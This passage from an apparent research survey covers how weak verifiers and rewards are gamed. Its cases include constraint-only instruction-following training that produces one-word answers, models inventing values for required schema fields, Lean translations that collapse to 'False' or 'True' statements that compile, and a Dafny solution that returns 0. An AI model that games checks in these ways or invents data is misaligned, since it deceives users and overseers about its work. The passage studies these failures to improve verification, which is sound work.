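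Ray also ran a search that kept and modified the templates that scored well. When the loose verifier supplied the reward, the average reward reached 1.0, but only 15% of the outputs satisfied the strict verifier. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, both figures were 79%. The search didn't use a language model, so the results can't be used to predict what a trained model would do.

The faults in the loose verifier were deliberate, so the study doesn't show how common such faults are in real harnesses. All 500 calls were incorrect, so it also could not measure how often a verifier rejects correct tool calls. A verifier that rejected everything would match the strict verifier's result of accepting 0 of the 500. The strict verifier did accept some calls in the search experiment, but how many correct calls it would reject is unknown.

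Ray also ran 80 of the bad calls through jsonschema, an open-source validator. It accepted none of them, but it never applied the schema because none of the 80 strings had parsed as JSON. Ray reports this and recommends counting parse errors separately from schema rejections.

### Valid records with wrong values

Models also produce valid JSON with wrong values when nobody is searching for exploits. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from text. The largest part has 5,000 records based on questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia passages. In one record, a passage describes the film director Hal Ashby as American and another describes Ciro Ippolito as Italian. The model must return both names with their nationalities, a true-or-false field for whether the nationalities match, and a sentence of reasoning.

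A program first checks that the output parses and matches the schema. Output that fails gets no credit for its values. Otherwise, the program compares each value with the reference answer and counts exact matches. The table shows five of the models, with scores weighted toward complex schemas.

| Model | Outputs that match the schema | Values correct | Records entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
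| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 99.1% | 77.4% | 41.6% |
| Schematron-8B | 99.0% | 75.4% | 38.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% |

Among models with more than 97% schema compliance, 17% to 25% of values were wrong. Singh and colleagues give the range as 17% to 31% in their text, but the 31% is from GPT-OSS-20B, whose compliance was well below 97%. Schema compliance was also a poor guide for choosing a model. GLM-4.7 had the highest share of correct values of all 21 models, but it matched the schema less often than Schematron-8B, whose share of correct values was about 8 percentage points lower.

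The error rates are probably overstated, because exact matching rejects some correct answers, such as "USA" when the reference has "United States", or a correct list with its items in a different order. GPT-5.4 scored 88.7% on a softer measure that gives credit for shared words. Singh and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the text records still had errors in the reference answers after review, before they corrected the ones they had found.

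Longer sources were much harder. On 115 meeting transcripts, the best model got 23.7% of values right, although 86.0% of its outputs matched the schema. For one transcript, a model gave the age range of a product's target market as "25 to 35" when the reference answer was "15 to 35 years", an error a reader would notice only by checking the transcript.

Singh and colleagues repeated the transcript test on three models with the provider enforcing the schema. The share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Enforcement can make a record pass the first check when it would otherwise fail, but it adds no information about what the speakers said.

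### Required fields without evidence

In ordinary use, unlike in that benchmark, the source may not contain the answer, and a schema can then leave the model with no truthful way to fill in a field. An example in Anthropic's guide extracts data from "Invoice #12345, Date: 2024-01-15, Total: $500.00". Its schema requires a customer name and a list of items, and the text has neither. An empty name and an empty list would be valid, but so would a plausible invented name. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, which can lead to hallucinations when the input doesn't fit it. The same guide tells developers to mark every field as required and to allow `null` for optional ones.

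Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how often models invent a value in this situation. The main test uses 40 invented social-media posts. Each comes with counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and the question is how people reacted. Any specific answer is an invention, because the input has no reactions in it. The input and the question stay the same while the answer format changes:

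- In the prose format, the model answers in two to four sentences and can say that there is no evidence.
- The JSON format with an escape value has the same kind of fields as a normal form, but each also accepts "insufficient_evidence" or `null`.
- The JSON format with required fields asks for a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction, with no escape value.

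A program scores the JSON answers by checking whether the fields hold specific values. Usman defines the *coerced fabrication rate* as the share of answers with invented values when the fields are required. The *escape utilization rate* is the share of answers without invented values when the schema includes the escape value. A language model scores the prose answers, and a second judge from a different model family agreed with it 93% of the time. In a control version with three real replies, a specific answer is correct, so a model that always answers "insufficient evidence" scores badly.

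The table gives the percentage of answers with invented reactions. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except that Opus 4.8 had 53 in each JSON format.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
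| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. GPT-5.5's results are strong evidence for this, since it invented reactions in 2% of its prose answers and 100% of its answers with required fields. The form made less difference for most of the other models. Eight of the nine open-weight models (the first nine rows) already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers, and Sonnet 4.6 did so slightly more often in prose than in JSON.

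Haiku 4.5's rate fell instead, from 55% in prose to zero with required fields. In all 40 trials with required fields, it broke the schema and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the form. Opus 4.8 did the same in 39 of 53 trials. These were the better answers, but a harness that checks only the schema would reject them and accept every one of GPT-5.5's inventions. In a collection of Haiku's refusals and GPT-5.5's forms, none of the good outputs would pass and all of the bad ones would, so *J*, Rad and colleagues' difference in pass rates, would be −1, its lowest possible value.

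Adding an escape value to the schema reduced GPT-5.5's inventions from 100% to 0%. It had no effect on six of the open-weight models and little on two others, while Gemma 4 26B's rate fell from 100% to 60%. Haiku 4.5 did worse with an escape value, filling in 58% of the forms with inventions, whereas it had refused every form that lacked one. A developer therefore has to test whether a particular model uses the escape value.

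The models that ignored the escape value may not have noticed it, so Usman ran five open-weight models with constrained decoding, which let them produce only valid forms. In 40 trials each, none of them used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Two of them used it, 12 times in all, for a field on how controversial the post was. Usman takes this to mean that the models avoid the escape value where using it would mean not giving an answer. That is possible, but 9 of the 12 uses came from one model, so the evidence for a general pattern is weak.

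Prompt instructions were not a dependable substitute. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it stopped Phi-4's inventions entirely but changed nothing for four of six models, including GPT-5.5. This comparison had only ten trials per model.

Whether a model invents a value also depends on the kind of field. In a second test, Usman used 20 customer-support tickets whose only message was that nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment from the fixed list for all 20, typically "frustrated", but it never invented a customer quote. The quote field accepted any text, so the model wrote that no quote was available. A fixed list doesn't allow that answer unless it includes a value such as "unknown", and Usman suggests that developers scan their schemas for required fixed-list fields without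 one.

The three Claude models invented nothing about these customers in any format. Sonnet 4.6 had invented reactions to 90% of the posts, so a model's result on one form does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, and Opus returned a JSON object of its own design with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This object is machine-readable but does not match the original schema. When the tickets included the transcript, the four commercial models filled in every required field correctly, so the refusals were a response to the missing evidence.

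Both tests use artificial inputs, and the schema check still covers only format when the schema includes an escape value. An object with "insufficient_evidence" in every field is valid whether or not the source has the answer. Only the control version, in which the evidence is present, can show that a model is overusing that value.

### Correct content in the wrong shape

A schema can also reject good work. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, ran nine models through a pipeline that extracts entities from a question, gathers facts about them and writes an answer. Each entity needs an identifier of 3 to 31 characters that starts with a lower-case letter. For an entity whose name was a street address, a model returned `888_7th_avenue`. The validator rejected this faithful version of the name because it starts with a digit. Adding a word such as "building" in front would have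 satisfied the rule, but the task didn't specify which word to add.

Length limits caused more of these failures. Verma had capped one field at 250 characters and another at 400, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote slightly more, such as 251 to 315 characters in the first field. Of its 178 outputs, 28 failed validation, but only 10 failed when Verma validated the same outputs again with higher caps. Verma didn't test whether the content was correct, so the 18 outputs that passed only under the higher caps are not proven false rejections. Still, unless a later program needs the shorter text, the lower caps only added failures.

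Benchmarks for coding agents have similar rules, which the instructions sometimes omit. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) audited difficult tasks from more than 30 agent benchmarks and rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In one task from SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to change existing software, the tests require particular labels in the web page and particular wording in log messages. The instructions mention neither, so a correct solution fails. In a task set from CRustBench, agents must translate C code into Rust, and the tests reject correct translations whose function signatures differ from the reference. The audit covered only tasks that leading models rarely passed, where one would expect many false rejections, so the one-third figure doesn't apply to benchmarks in general.

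Relaxing the format rules recovers only some of the rejected outputs. The most common failure in Verma's study was a *fence*, three backticks before and after the JSON that mark it as code in a chat window. A strict parser rejects the whole output even if the JSON inside is correct. Verma removed the fences from 681 such outputs and validated the contents. Only 327 (48%) passed, and nearly all of the others had a field that was too long.

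These hidden violations also interfered with retries. After each failure, the harness sent the model the error message and let it try again, up to three times. For a fenced output, the error message covered only the invalid JSON, not the overlong field. All 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts had fences and failed. It eventually succeeded in 451 cases. In the other 24, it ran out of attempts with a field still over its limit, and that same field had been too long from the first attempt. Verma proposes removing the fence first and returning whatever errors remain, but has not tested whether this leads to more successes.

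Some format rules also prevent errors in the next program that uses the output. The second step of Verma's pipeline files its facts under the identifiers from the first step. If the harness accepted any spelling, the first step could write `888_7th_avenue` and the second `888_seventh_ave`, and the facts would no longer be attached to the right entity. The developer could let identifiers start with a digit, but she would still need a check that both steps use the same identifier for each entity.

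## Instruction-following training that checks only the output constraints

Users also put rules about form into ordinary prompts, such as "Explain why electric buses lose range in winter, and use no commas." The first half of this prompt is the *request*, and the second half is a *constraint* on the answer. A program can check the constraint by searching for commas, but it would accept the answer "Cold" as well as a full explanation. Unlike the 800-word minimum for the bus report, this rule comes from the user, so passing the check is necessary for following the prompt. Researchers first used such checks to measure models and then to train them.

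### From a benchmark to a reward

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the IFEval benchmark because human graders are slow and expensive, and a grading model can be wrong. The benchmark avoids instructions with no clear standard, such as "write with a funny tone", and uses 25 kinds that a short program can check. These include a word limit, a required keyword, an answer entirely in capitals, and a title in double angle brackets. Each of the 541 prompts combines a request with one or more of these constraints, and the program checks only the constraints.

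A simple text comparison fails if the user asks for an email that ends with a particular sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold. To limit such false rejections, Zhou and colleagues added a *loose* score, which repeats the check after removing bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. They note that this can cause false passes, since an answer that breaks a word limit may pass once its first line is gone. IFEval has no score for whether the answer addresses the request.

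Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, and concluded that most models had overfitted to its 25 constraints. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts with 58 new constraints, such as writing two statements for every question. Leading models of the time scored below 50% on it.

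IFTrain is a set of 29 constraints for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), with checking programs that are used to compute the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models, had already applied RLVR to checkable constraints. The IFTrain recipe puts several constraints in each prompt and adds up the credit for those the answer meets. The reward does not depend on the rest of the request, so this method can conveniently be called "constraint-only training".

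The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge answers to general requests.

| Benchmark | Before | Constraint-only training | With a preference reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues warn about the drop in the last row. When a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, many models prioritize the recipe, while models trained only on the constraints tend to prioritize the constraint. GPT-4.1 rated answers against the prompts with the constraints removed, and it gave the original model's answers higher ratings on both benchmarks.

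One example prompt is a problem about how far a flower shop should cut its price to maximise its profit. The answer is 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The response also had to include at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted passages. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem.

The last column of the table shows their remedy, a *reward model* that predicts how much people would like an answer. If an answer had earned credit for its constraints, its reward rose by 1 when the reward model scored it above a threshold and fell by 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but left a gain of only 4.5 points on IFBench.

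Developers still train models by checking only the output constraints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 1,400-step training stage of this kind, in which deterministic programs compute the rewards without a reward model.

### Full credit for five numbers

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured both constraint satisfaction and response quality. Constraint satisfaction is the percentage of IFBench prompts for which the answer meets every constraint under the loose check. Response quality is a rating from 1 to 10, by one or more language models, of how well the answer addresses the request.

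One prompt required DeepSeek V4 Pro to include exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit for the constraint, but three judging models rated the reply's quality 2.00 on average. Without the constraint, the model wrote a proper explanation that scored 9.33, and it could have included five numbers in that explanation.

Other leading models with higher constraint satisfaction also tended to have lower response quality. Yoon and colleagues compared some models' answers with and without constraints. These models all did well without constraints, and adding them lowered quality most in the models with the highest constraint satisfaction. Someone choosing a model could easily miss this because Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that compares models, measures instruction following only by constraint satisfaction on IFBench.

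Leading models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that training on constraints lowers quality. Olmo 3, a family of open models, allows a closer comparison because its developers released versions from several stages of training. The models learn first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and finally through RLVR (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of versions from before and after RLVR. In each pair, the later version had higher constraint satisfaction and lower quality. This result is only suggestive, because RLVR also covered other tasks, such as mathematics and code, which could have changed how the models answer.

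### Training runs that differ only in the reward

Yoon and colleagues therefore ran the training themselves on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and on Tulu 3 8B. The 95,373 training prompts each had one to five constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. The team tested the models on IFBench, which uses different constraints.

Averaged over the five cases, constraint-only training raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 44.93 but cut response quality from 4.51 to 2.96, and quality fell in every case. Quality did not fall in a second set of runs that used the same data and settings with a modified reward, so the reward is a much more likely cause of the drop than the data or the training itself.

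One prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The original model met the constraint with a short explanation that the judge rated 7. After constraint-only training, the model answered only "config", which also met the constraint but which the judge rated 1. Another prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with `!?!?` in place of bullet points. The trained model put `!?!?` in front of the four names and defined none of them.

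Short answers pass the checking program more often, even though it gives no extra credit for being short, because a long explanation can easily repeat a word six times and a one-word answer can't. Training therefore favours short answers, as it favoured the empty templates in the bus example. The measurements are consistent with this explanation. The original models had the most trouble with constraints on word choice, and for those constraints, constraint-only training produced the largest gain in satisfaction, the largest loss of quality and much shorter answers.

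*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme collapse. As Qwen2.5-7B trained on IFTrain, the median length of its answers to a separate set of prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps, by which time the reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 after 390. One prompt was for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered "China" and earned the full reward.

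### The missing term

Yoon and colleagues explain the loss of quality with Bayes' rule. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraint and *y* the answer. The model should give answers that are probable given both *x* and *c*, and this probability splits into parts:

*p(y | x, c) = p(c | x, y) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)*

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer maximises

*log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x)*

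Constraint-only training uses a program to check whether an answer meets the constraint. It leaves out how likely the answer is given the request alone. For example, if the constraint is to repeat no word, the answer "Config" passes, but it is a very unlikely reply to someone who wants a function explained.

To estimate the second term, Yoon and colleagues show the request without the constraint to the model from before training and average the log-probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. Answers from Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning averaged −1.50 before training, a typical probability of 22% per token, and −5.91 after constraint-only training, or about 0.3% per token.

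When Yoon and colleagues tried the obvious fix of adding this likelihood to the reward, quality fell even lower than under constraint-only training, and the average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, mostly through repetition. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens probably contributed to this. Bayes' rule calls for their sum, which goes down with every added token. The average goes up whenever the next token is easier to predict than the earlier ones were on average, and a phrase is very easy to predict once the answer has repeated it many times.

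### A bonus with limits

Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards an answer for having a normal likelihood instead of the highest possible one. Before training starts, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraint and once without. Yoon and colleagues compute the average log-likelihood of both answers given the request alone. The constrained answer supplies a lower bound, ℓ₀, and the unconstrained answer an upper bound, ℓ₁. During training, the reward depends on where a new answer's likelihood falls:

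- Below ℓ₀, the answer earns the ordinary constraint reward, which is the share of constraints it meets.
- From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁, it earns the constraint reward plus 0.1, provided it meets at least one constraint.
- Above ℓ₁, it earns nothing, since such a predictable answer may be repetitive.

If ℓ₀ happens to be higher than ℓ₁, no answer to that prompt can earn the bonus.

Suppose that a prompt has one constraint and that the bounds are −1.6 and −0.9. A one-word answer that meets the constraint with a value of −5 earns 1, a full explanation that meets it with a value of −1.2 earns 1.1, and a repetitive answer with a value of −0.5 earns 0. The 0.1 bonus is small, but it is the only difference in reward when all the answers in a GRPO group meet the constraint and none is above the upper bound. A full explanation that breaks the constraint still earns 0, which is less than the one-word answer earns.

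The table shows what each part of the reward does for Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints plus likelihood, no bounds | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
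| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, the one-word answers also get the bonus, and the result is much like constraint-only training. Removing the upper bound makes answers longer and more predictable and lowers their quality somewhat.

Across all five cases, CALIF reached an average constraint satisfaction of 34.64 and a response quality of 4.59. Quality was slightly above its starting level of 4.51, but satisfaction was about 10 points lower than under constraint-only training, and CALIF kept well under half of the satisfaction gain from that training.

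A simpler safeguard, a stronger *KL penalty*, gave a worse tradeoff between quality and constraint satisfaction. RLVR often includes this penalty to discourage the model from drifting away from its original behaviour. When Yoon and colleagues strengthened it in constraint-only training of Qwen3-1.7B until quality was back at 3.98, constraint satisfaction was only 23.00, barely above where it had started.

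### Whether lower quality is the price of the constraint

A user who asks for a constraint may be choosing a worse answer to the rest of the request. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. Even the best such summary will be worse than an ordinary one, whatever the training method.

Some of the missing text may also be text the user didn't want. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of scientific instruction following, compared Qwen3-8B's answers to IFEval before and after training with a constraint checker. The trained model passed 48 prompts that the original had failed, but the net gain was 15, so it must also have failed 33 that the original had passed. The improvements clustered in constraints that penalise extra "helpful" text. A judge who values thorough answers might mark the shorter ones down.

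The average fall from 4.51 to 2.96 is not conclusive. The original models failed nearly three quarters of the prompts, so many of their answers had not lost any quality by meeting the constraint.

A better test includes only prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training. On these prompts, constraint-only training still lowered quality by 1.26 points on average, while CALIF changed it by +0.01. The constraints can't explain this part of the loss, because the original model had already met them at its earlier level of quality.

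The prompts where the original model failed and the trained one passed are harder to judge. On these, quality fell by 2.05 points under constraint-only training and by 0.28 under CALIF. But CALIF passed fewer prompts, perhaps the ones whose constraints are easy to combine with a good answer. Its constraint satisfaction was 10 points lower, and some of that gap may come from prompts where meeting the constraint rules out a good answer. On those prompts, a user who needs the format for a technical reason might reasonably prefer the model with constraint-only training.

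### Evidence that does not need a judge

All the quality ratings come from language models, which make errors. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge for the training runs. Its instructions list depth and creativity among the criteria, so a short answer can lose points even if it is correct. Yoon and colleagues also had it compare 1,500 pairs of answers directly, in both orders. It chose CALIF's answer in 1,065 pairs and the constraint-only answer in 222, and the rest counted as ties. Using both orders guards against a bias toward whichever answer comes first, but not against a bias toward longer answers.

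The models were also tested on three benchmarks that break an instruction into specific requirements, many of them about content. CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while constraint-only training did so in 14. These results are a check on the general ratings, although language models do much of the grading on these benchmarks too.

The collapse in length can be measured without a judge, and so can the shortcuts that Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested for in *IFDECORATOR*. They wrote trap prompts that invite a shortcut and searched the answers for it with fixed patterns. One trap asks for a blog title in double angle brackets "like `<<title>>`", and a model falls into it by returning `<<title>>` itself. Other patterns catch dummy list entries, pointless repetition and copied section markers. The traps don't affect the reward, so training does not push the model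 to avoid them.

When the reward came only from checking scripts, the share of traps the model fell for peaked at 66%. The rate in ordinary use would presumably be lower, since Guo and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke this behaviour. A KL penalty did not prevent the behaviour.

### Rewards that also check content

To address this, Guo and colleagues use a language model to check whether an answer fulfils the intent of the instruction. An answer earns the reward only if it passes both this check and the constraint checks. They report that this cut the rate of caught shortcuts from 14.53% to 7.60%. A version trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any of their models trained with it, but triggered many more traps.

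A judge model's rating can replace the likelihood as the basis for CALIF's bonus. Yoon and colleagues gave the 0.1 bonus to Tulu 3 8B answers that a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated above average. Response quality was higher than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23), but constraint satisfaction was lower (26.89 against 29.78). The higher quality score is unsurprising because the judges in training and in the final test used the same instructions. CALIF also needs less compute because it doesn't use a second model.

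*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to check length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to check "soft" constraints such as style and content. Each check returns 0 or 1, and the reward is the average of the two. The training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and more than three quarters of the constraints are soft.

Training with both the judge and the programs raised an early version of Tulu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval. On CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, the score rose from 63 to 72. When Peng and colleagues removed the judge and kept only the programs, the CFBench score fell to 59, below the original 63. This is a slightly unfair test of using programs alone, because without the judge most of the constraints in the training data earned no reward.

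The evidence on general answers is mixed. Peng and colleagues' Tulu model rose from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2, while Pyatkin and colleagues' model fell from 33.5 to 21.3. But the Tulu model had not yet had preference training, so it had more room to improve, and Peng and colleagues' other model slipped from 16.6 to 15.5. The judge in VerIF also checks the listed soft constraints, so the reward covers the request only as far as those constraints describe what the answer should contain. Computing rewards is also slow, taking about 80% of each training step's time with QwQ-32B on eight GPUs.

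LIFT, by Goldstein and colleagues, turns the request itself into constraints. Each task is to write a document that follows a given outline and meets constraints on particular sections. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must explain the tournament's origins and significance, be in German, and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. Programs check the language and the word's frequency, and a language model checks the two explanations by reading only that section.

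The table compares this training with the IFTrain run that ended in one-word answers. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B, and the scores are percentages after 180 steps.

| Benchmark | Before | IFTrain | LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT's own benchmark | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

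Each method did best on tests that resemble its training data. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which resemble neither, IFTrain lowered the scores slightly and LIFT raised them by less than a point. The methods differed more clearly in answer length. After 390 steps, 38% of the IFTrain model's answers had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8, and none of the LIFT model's did. Part of this difference comes from the tasks, since LIFT asks for whole documents. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on a version of LIFT without outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's. The answers did not collapse in that version either, although its topics still differed from IFTrain's.

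They say that a document which meets every formatting constraint without meaningful content scores close to zero, but their formula can give it much more. The outline counts for 10% of the reward, and all other constraints, including those on language and keywords, share the remaining 90%. Filler in German that mentions "tournament" three times would meet two of the four constraints on the history section. If every section were like that, a document of filler under the right headings would earn 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Training would still favour a real document, which could earn 1.

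That advantage depends on the judge's ability to recognise filler. Goldstein and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 305 text-constraint pairs. The judge accepted 221 of the 227 texts that people considered valid, but also 45 of the 78 that they considered invalid.

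## Formal mathematics statements checked only for compiling

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A small program at its core, the *kernel*, checks every step of a proof and is much harder to fool than a keyword count or a judge model. But someone first has to write the problem in Lean. *Autoformalization* is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a language such as Lean. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) reports that most work on the subject tests only whether the translated statements compile, meaning that Lean accepts them as well formed.

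### What compiling shows

Take the problem "Prove that 7 is the smallest natural number whose square is greater than 40." A faithful translation is:

```
theorem smallest :
    7 ^ 2 > 40 ∧ ∀ n : ℕ, n ^ 2 > 40 → 7 ≤ n := sorry
```

The first part means that 7² is greater than 40, and the second means that every natural number with this property is at least 7. Lean uses `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof. With it in place, the following statements also compile.

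| Statement | Meaning | Can anyone prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| `∃ n : ℕ, n ^ 2 > 40` | some natural number has a square above 40 | yes, with n = 100 |
| `∀ n : ℕ, n ^ 2 > 40 → 8 ≤ n` | every such number is at least 8 | no, because of 7 |
| `∀ n : ℕ, n < n → n = 7` | every number smaller than itself is 7 | yes, since there are none |
| `False` | a contradiction | no |

The compiler never receives the original problem, so its verdict can't depend on whether the translation is right.

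If Lean's kernel accepts a complete proof of a statement, the stated theorem follows from Lean's axioms. The harness still has to make sure that the kernel checked the proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one proof command report success without the usual kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, depended on this bug. Even a valid proof of the first statement in the table does not show that 7 is the smallest such number.

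Some wrong translations look right to a careful reader because Lean gives a value to expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. In Lean, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and so is 2 / 0. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a harness in which agents formalize and prove theorems, reports a similar problem with infinite sums. Lean's mathematics library assigns the value 0 to a divergent series, so a bound in one of the target theorems held even for such a series. The repaired theorem includes the condition that the sum exists.

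### How often compiling statements are wrong

People make these mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and certified a fault in 398 cases, such as a counterexample to the theorem or hypotheses that contradict each other. Some benchmarks appear in several versions, so these counts include some problems more than once. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts review the human-written statements in two of the benchmarks. The experts found errors in 16.4% of the statements in miniF2F, which has school competition problems, and 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which has undergraduate problems.

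*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between compiling and faithful translation for language models on 227 university-level statements. The study accepted a translation if it compiled and two judge models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and read compiler errors, had the largest gap. It compiled 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% met the full criterion. Human reviewers confirmed that 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points of difference were real translation errors. Compiler feedback produced most of the agent's gain in compilation, but nearly half of that gain came from unfaithful translations.

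Newer models do much better on these textbook statements. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own translations that it wrote without tools. The judge rejected 54 of the two newer models' translations that compiled. When Zhang and colleagues had other models review these, only 4 turned out to be translation errors. For the strongest models, most of the measured gap on this benchmark comes from the judge.

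### Training on the compile check alone

A small gap before training doesn't make the compile check a safe reward. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models to translate problems into Lean, using a simplified version of GRPO. The reward for a translation *y* of a problem *x* is:

*r(x, y) = 1 if y compiles and a judge model finds it consistent with x; otherwise r(x, y) = 0*

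The reward needs no reference translations, and the training set had only 859 problems. Huang and colleagues removed each of the two checks in turn to find out whether both were necessary. The table shows the share of translations that passed each check on ProofNet.

| Checks in the reward | Compiles | Judged consistent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile check only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Consistency check only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |
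| Both | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |

With the compile check alone, the model soon learned to give the same simple, irrelevant statement for different problems. One problem concerned a holomorphic function, which is a function of complex numbers that has a derivative. The task was to prove that such a function is constant if its imaginary part is. The model answered:

```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
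```

Only the name relates to the problem, and it refers to the wrong part of the function. With the consistency check alone, the model copied natural language from the problem into its answer. The judge accepted most of these answers, but almost none were valid Lean.

The collapse under the compile check resembles the one-word answers in instruction-following training. Before training, only 3.7% of one Qwen model's translations of textbook problems compiled, whereas `False` always compiles. Once every answer in a GRPO group compiles, they all earn the same reward, so the model gets no training signal to return to translating the problem.

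In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) also trained a Qwen model on ProofNet problems with a reward for compiling alone. A judge model measured faithfulness, but its scores did not affect the reward. Again the model learned to exploit the compile check with unfaithful statements. Anwar and colleagues give `theorem foo : True := trivial` as an example. Unlike the theorem that states `False`, this one has a complete and valid proof, so a harness that also required a proof would still accept it.

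### Programs proved against a weak specification

A formally verified program can still fail to do its job. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes a *postcondition*, a requirement on the result, and the verifier tries to prove that the program meets it for every permitted input. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 programming tasks with Dafny specifications. The reward was 1 if a program passed verification, 0.1 if it built but did not pass, and 0 otherwise.

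The average reward on 265 other tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then looked at what the model had written. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was:

```
ensures result >= 0
```

The model's entire solution was:

```
result := 0;
```

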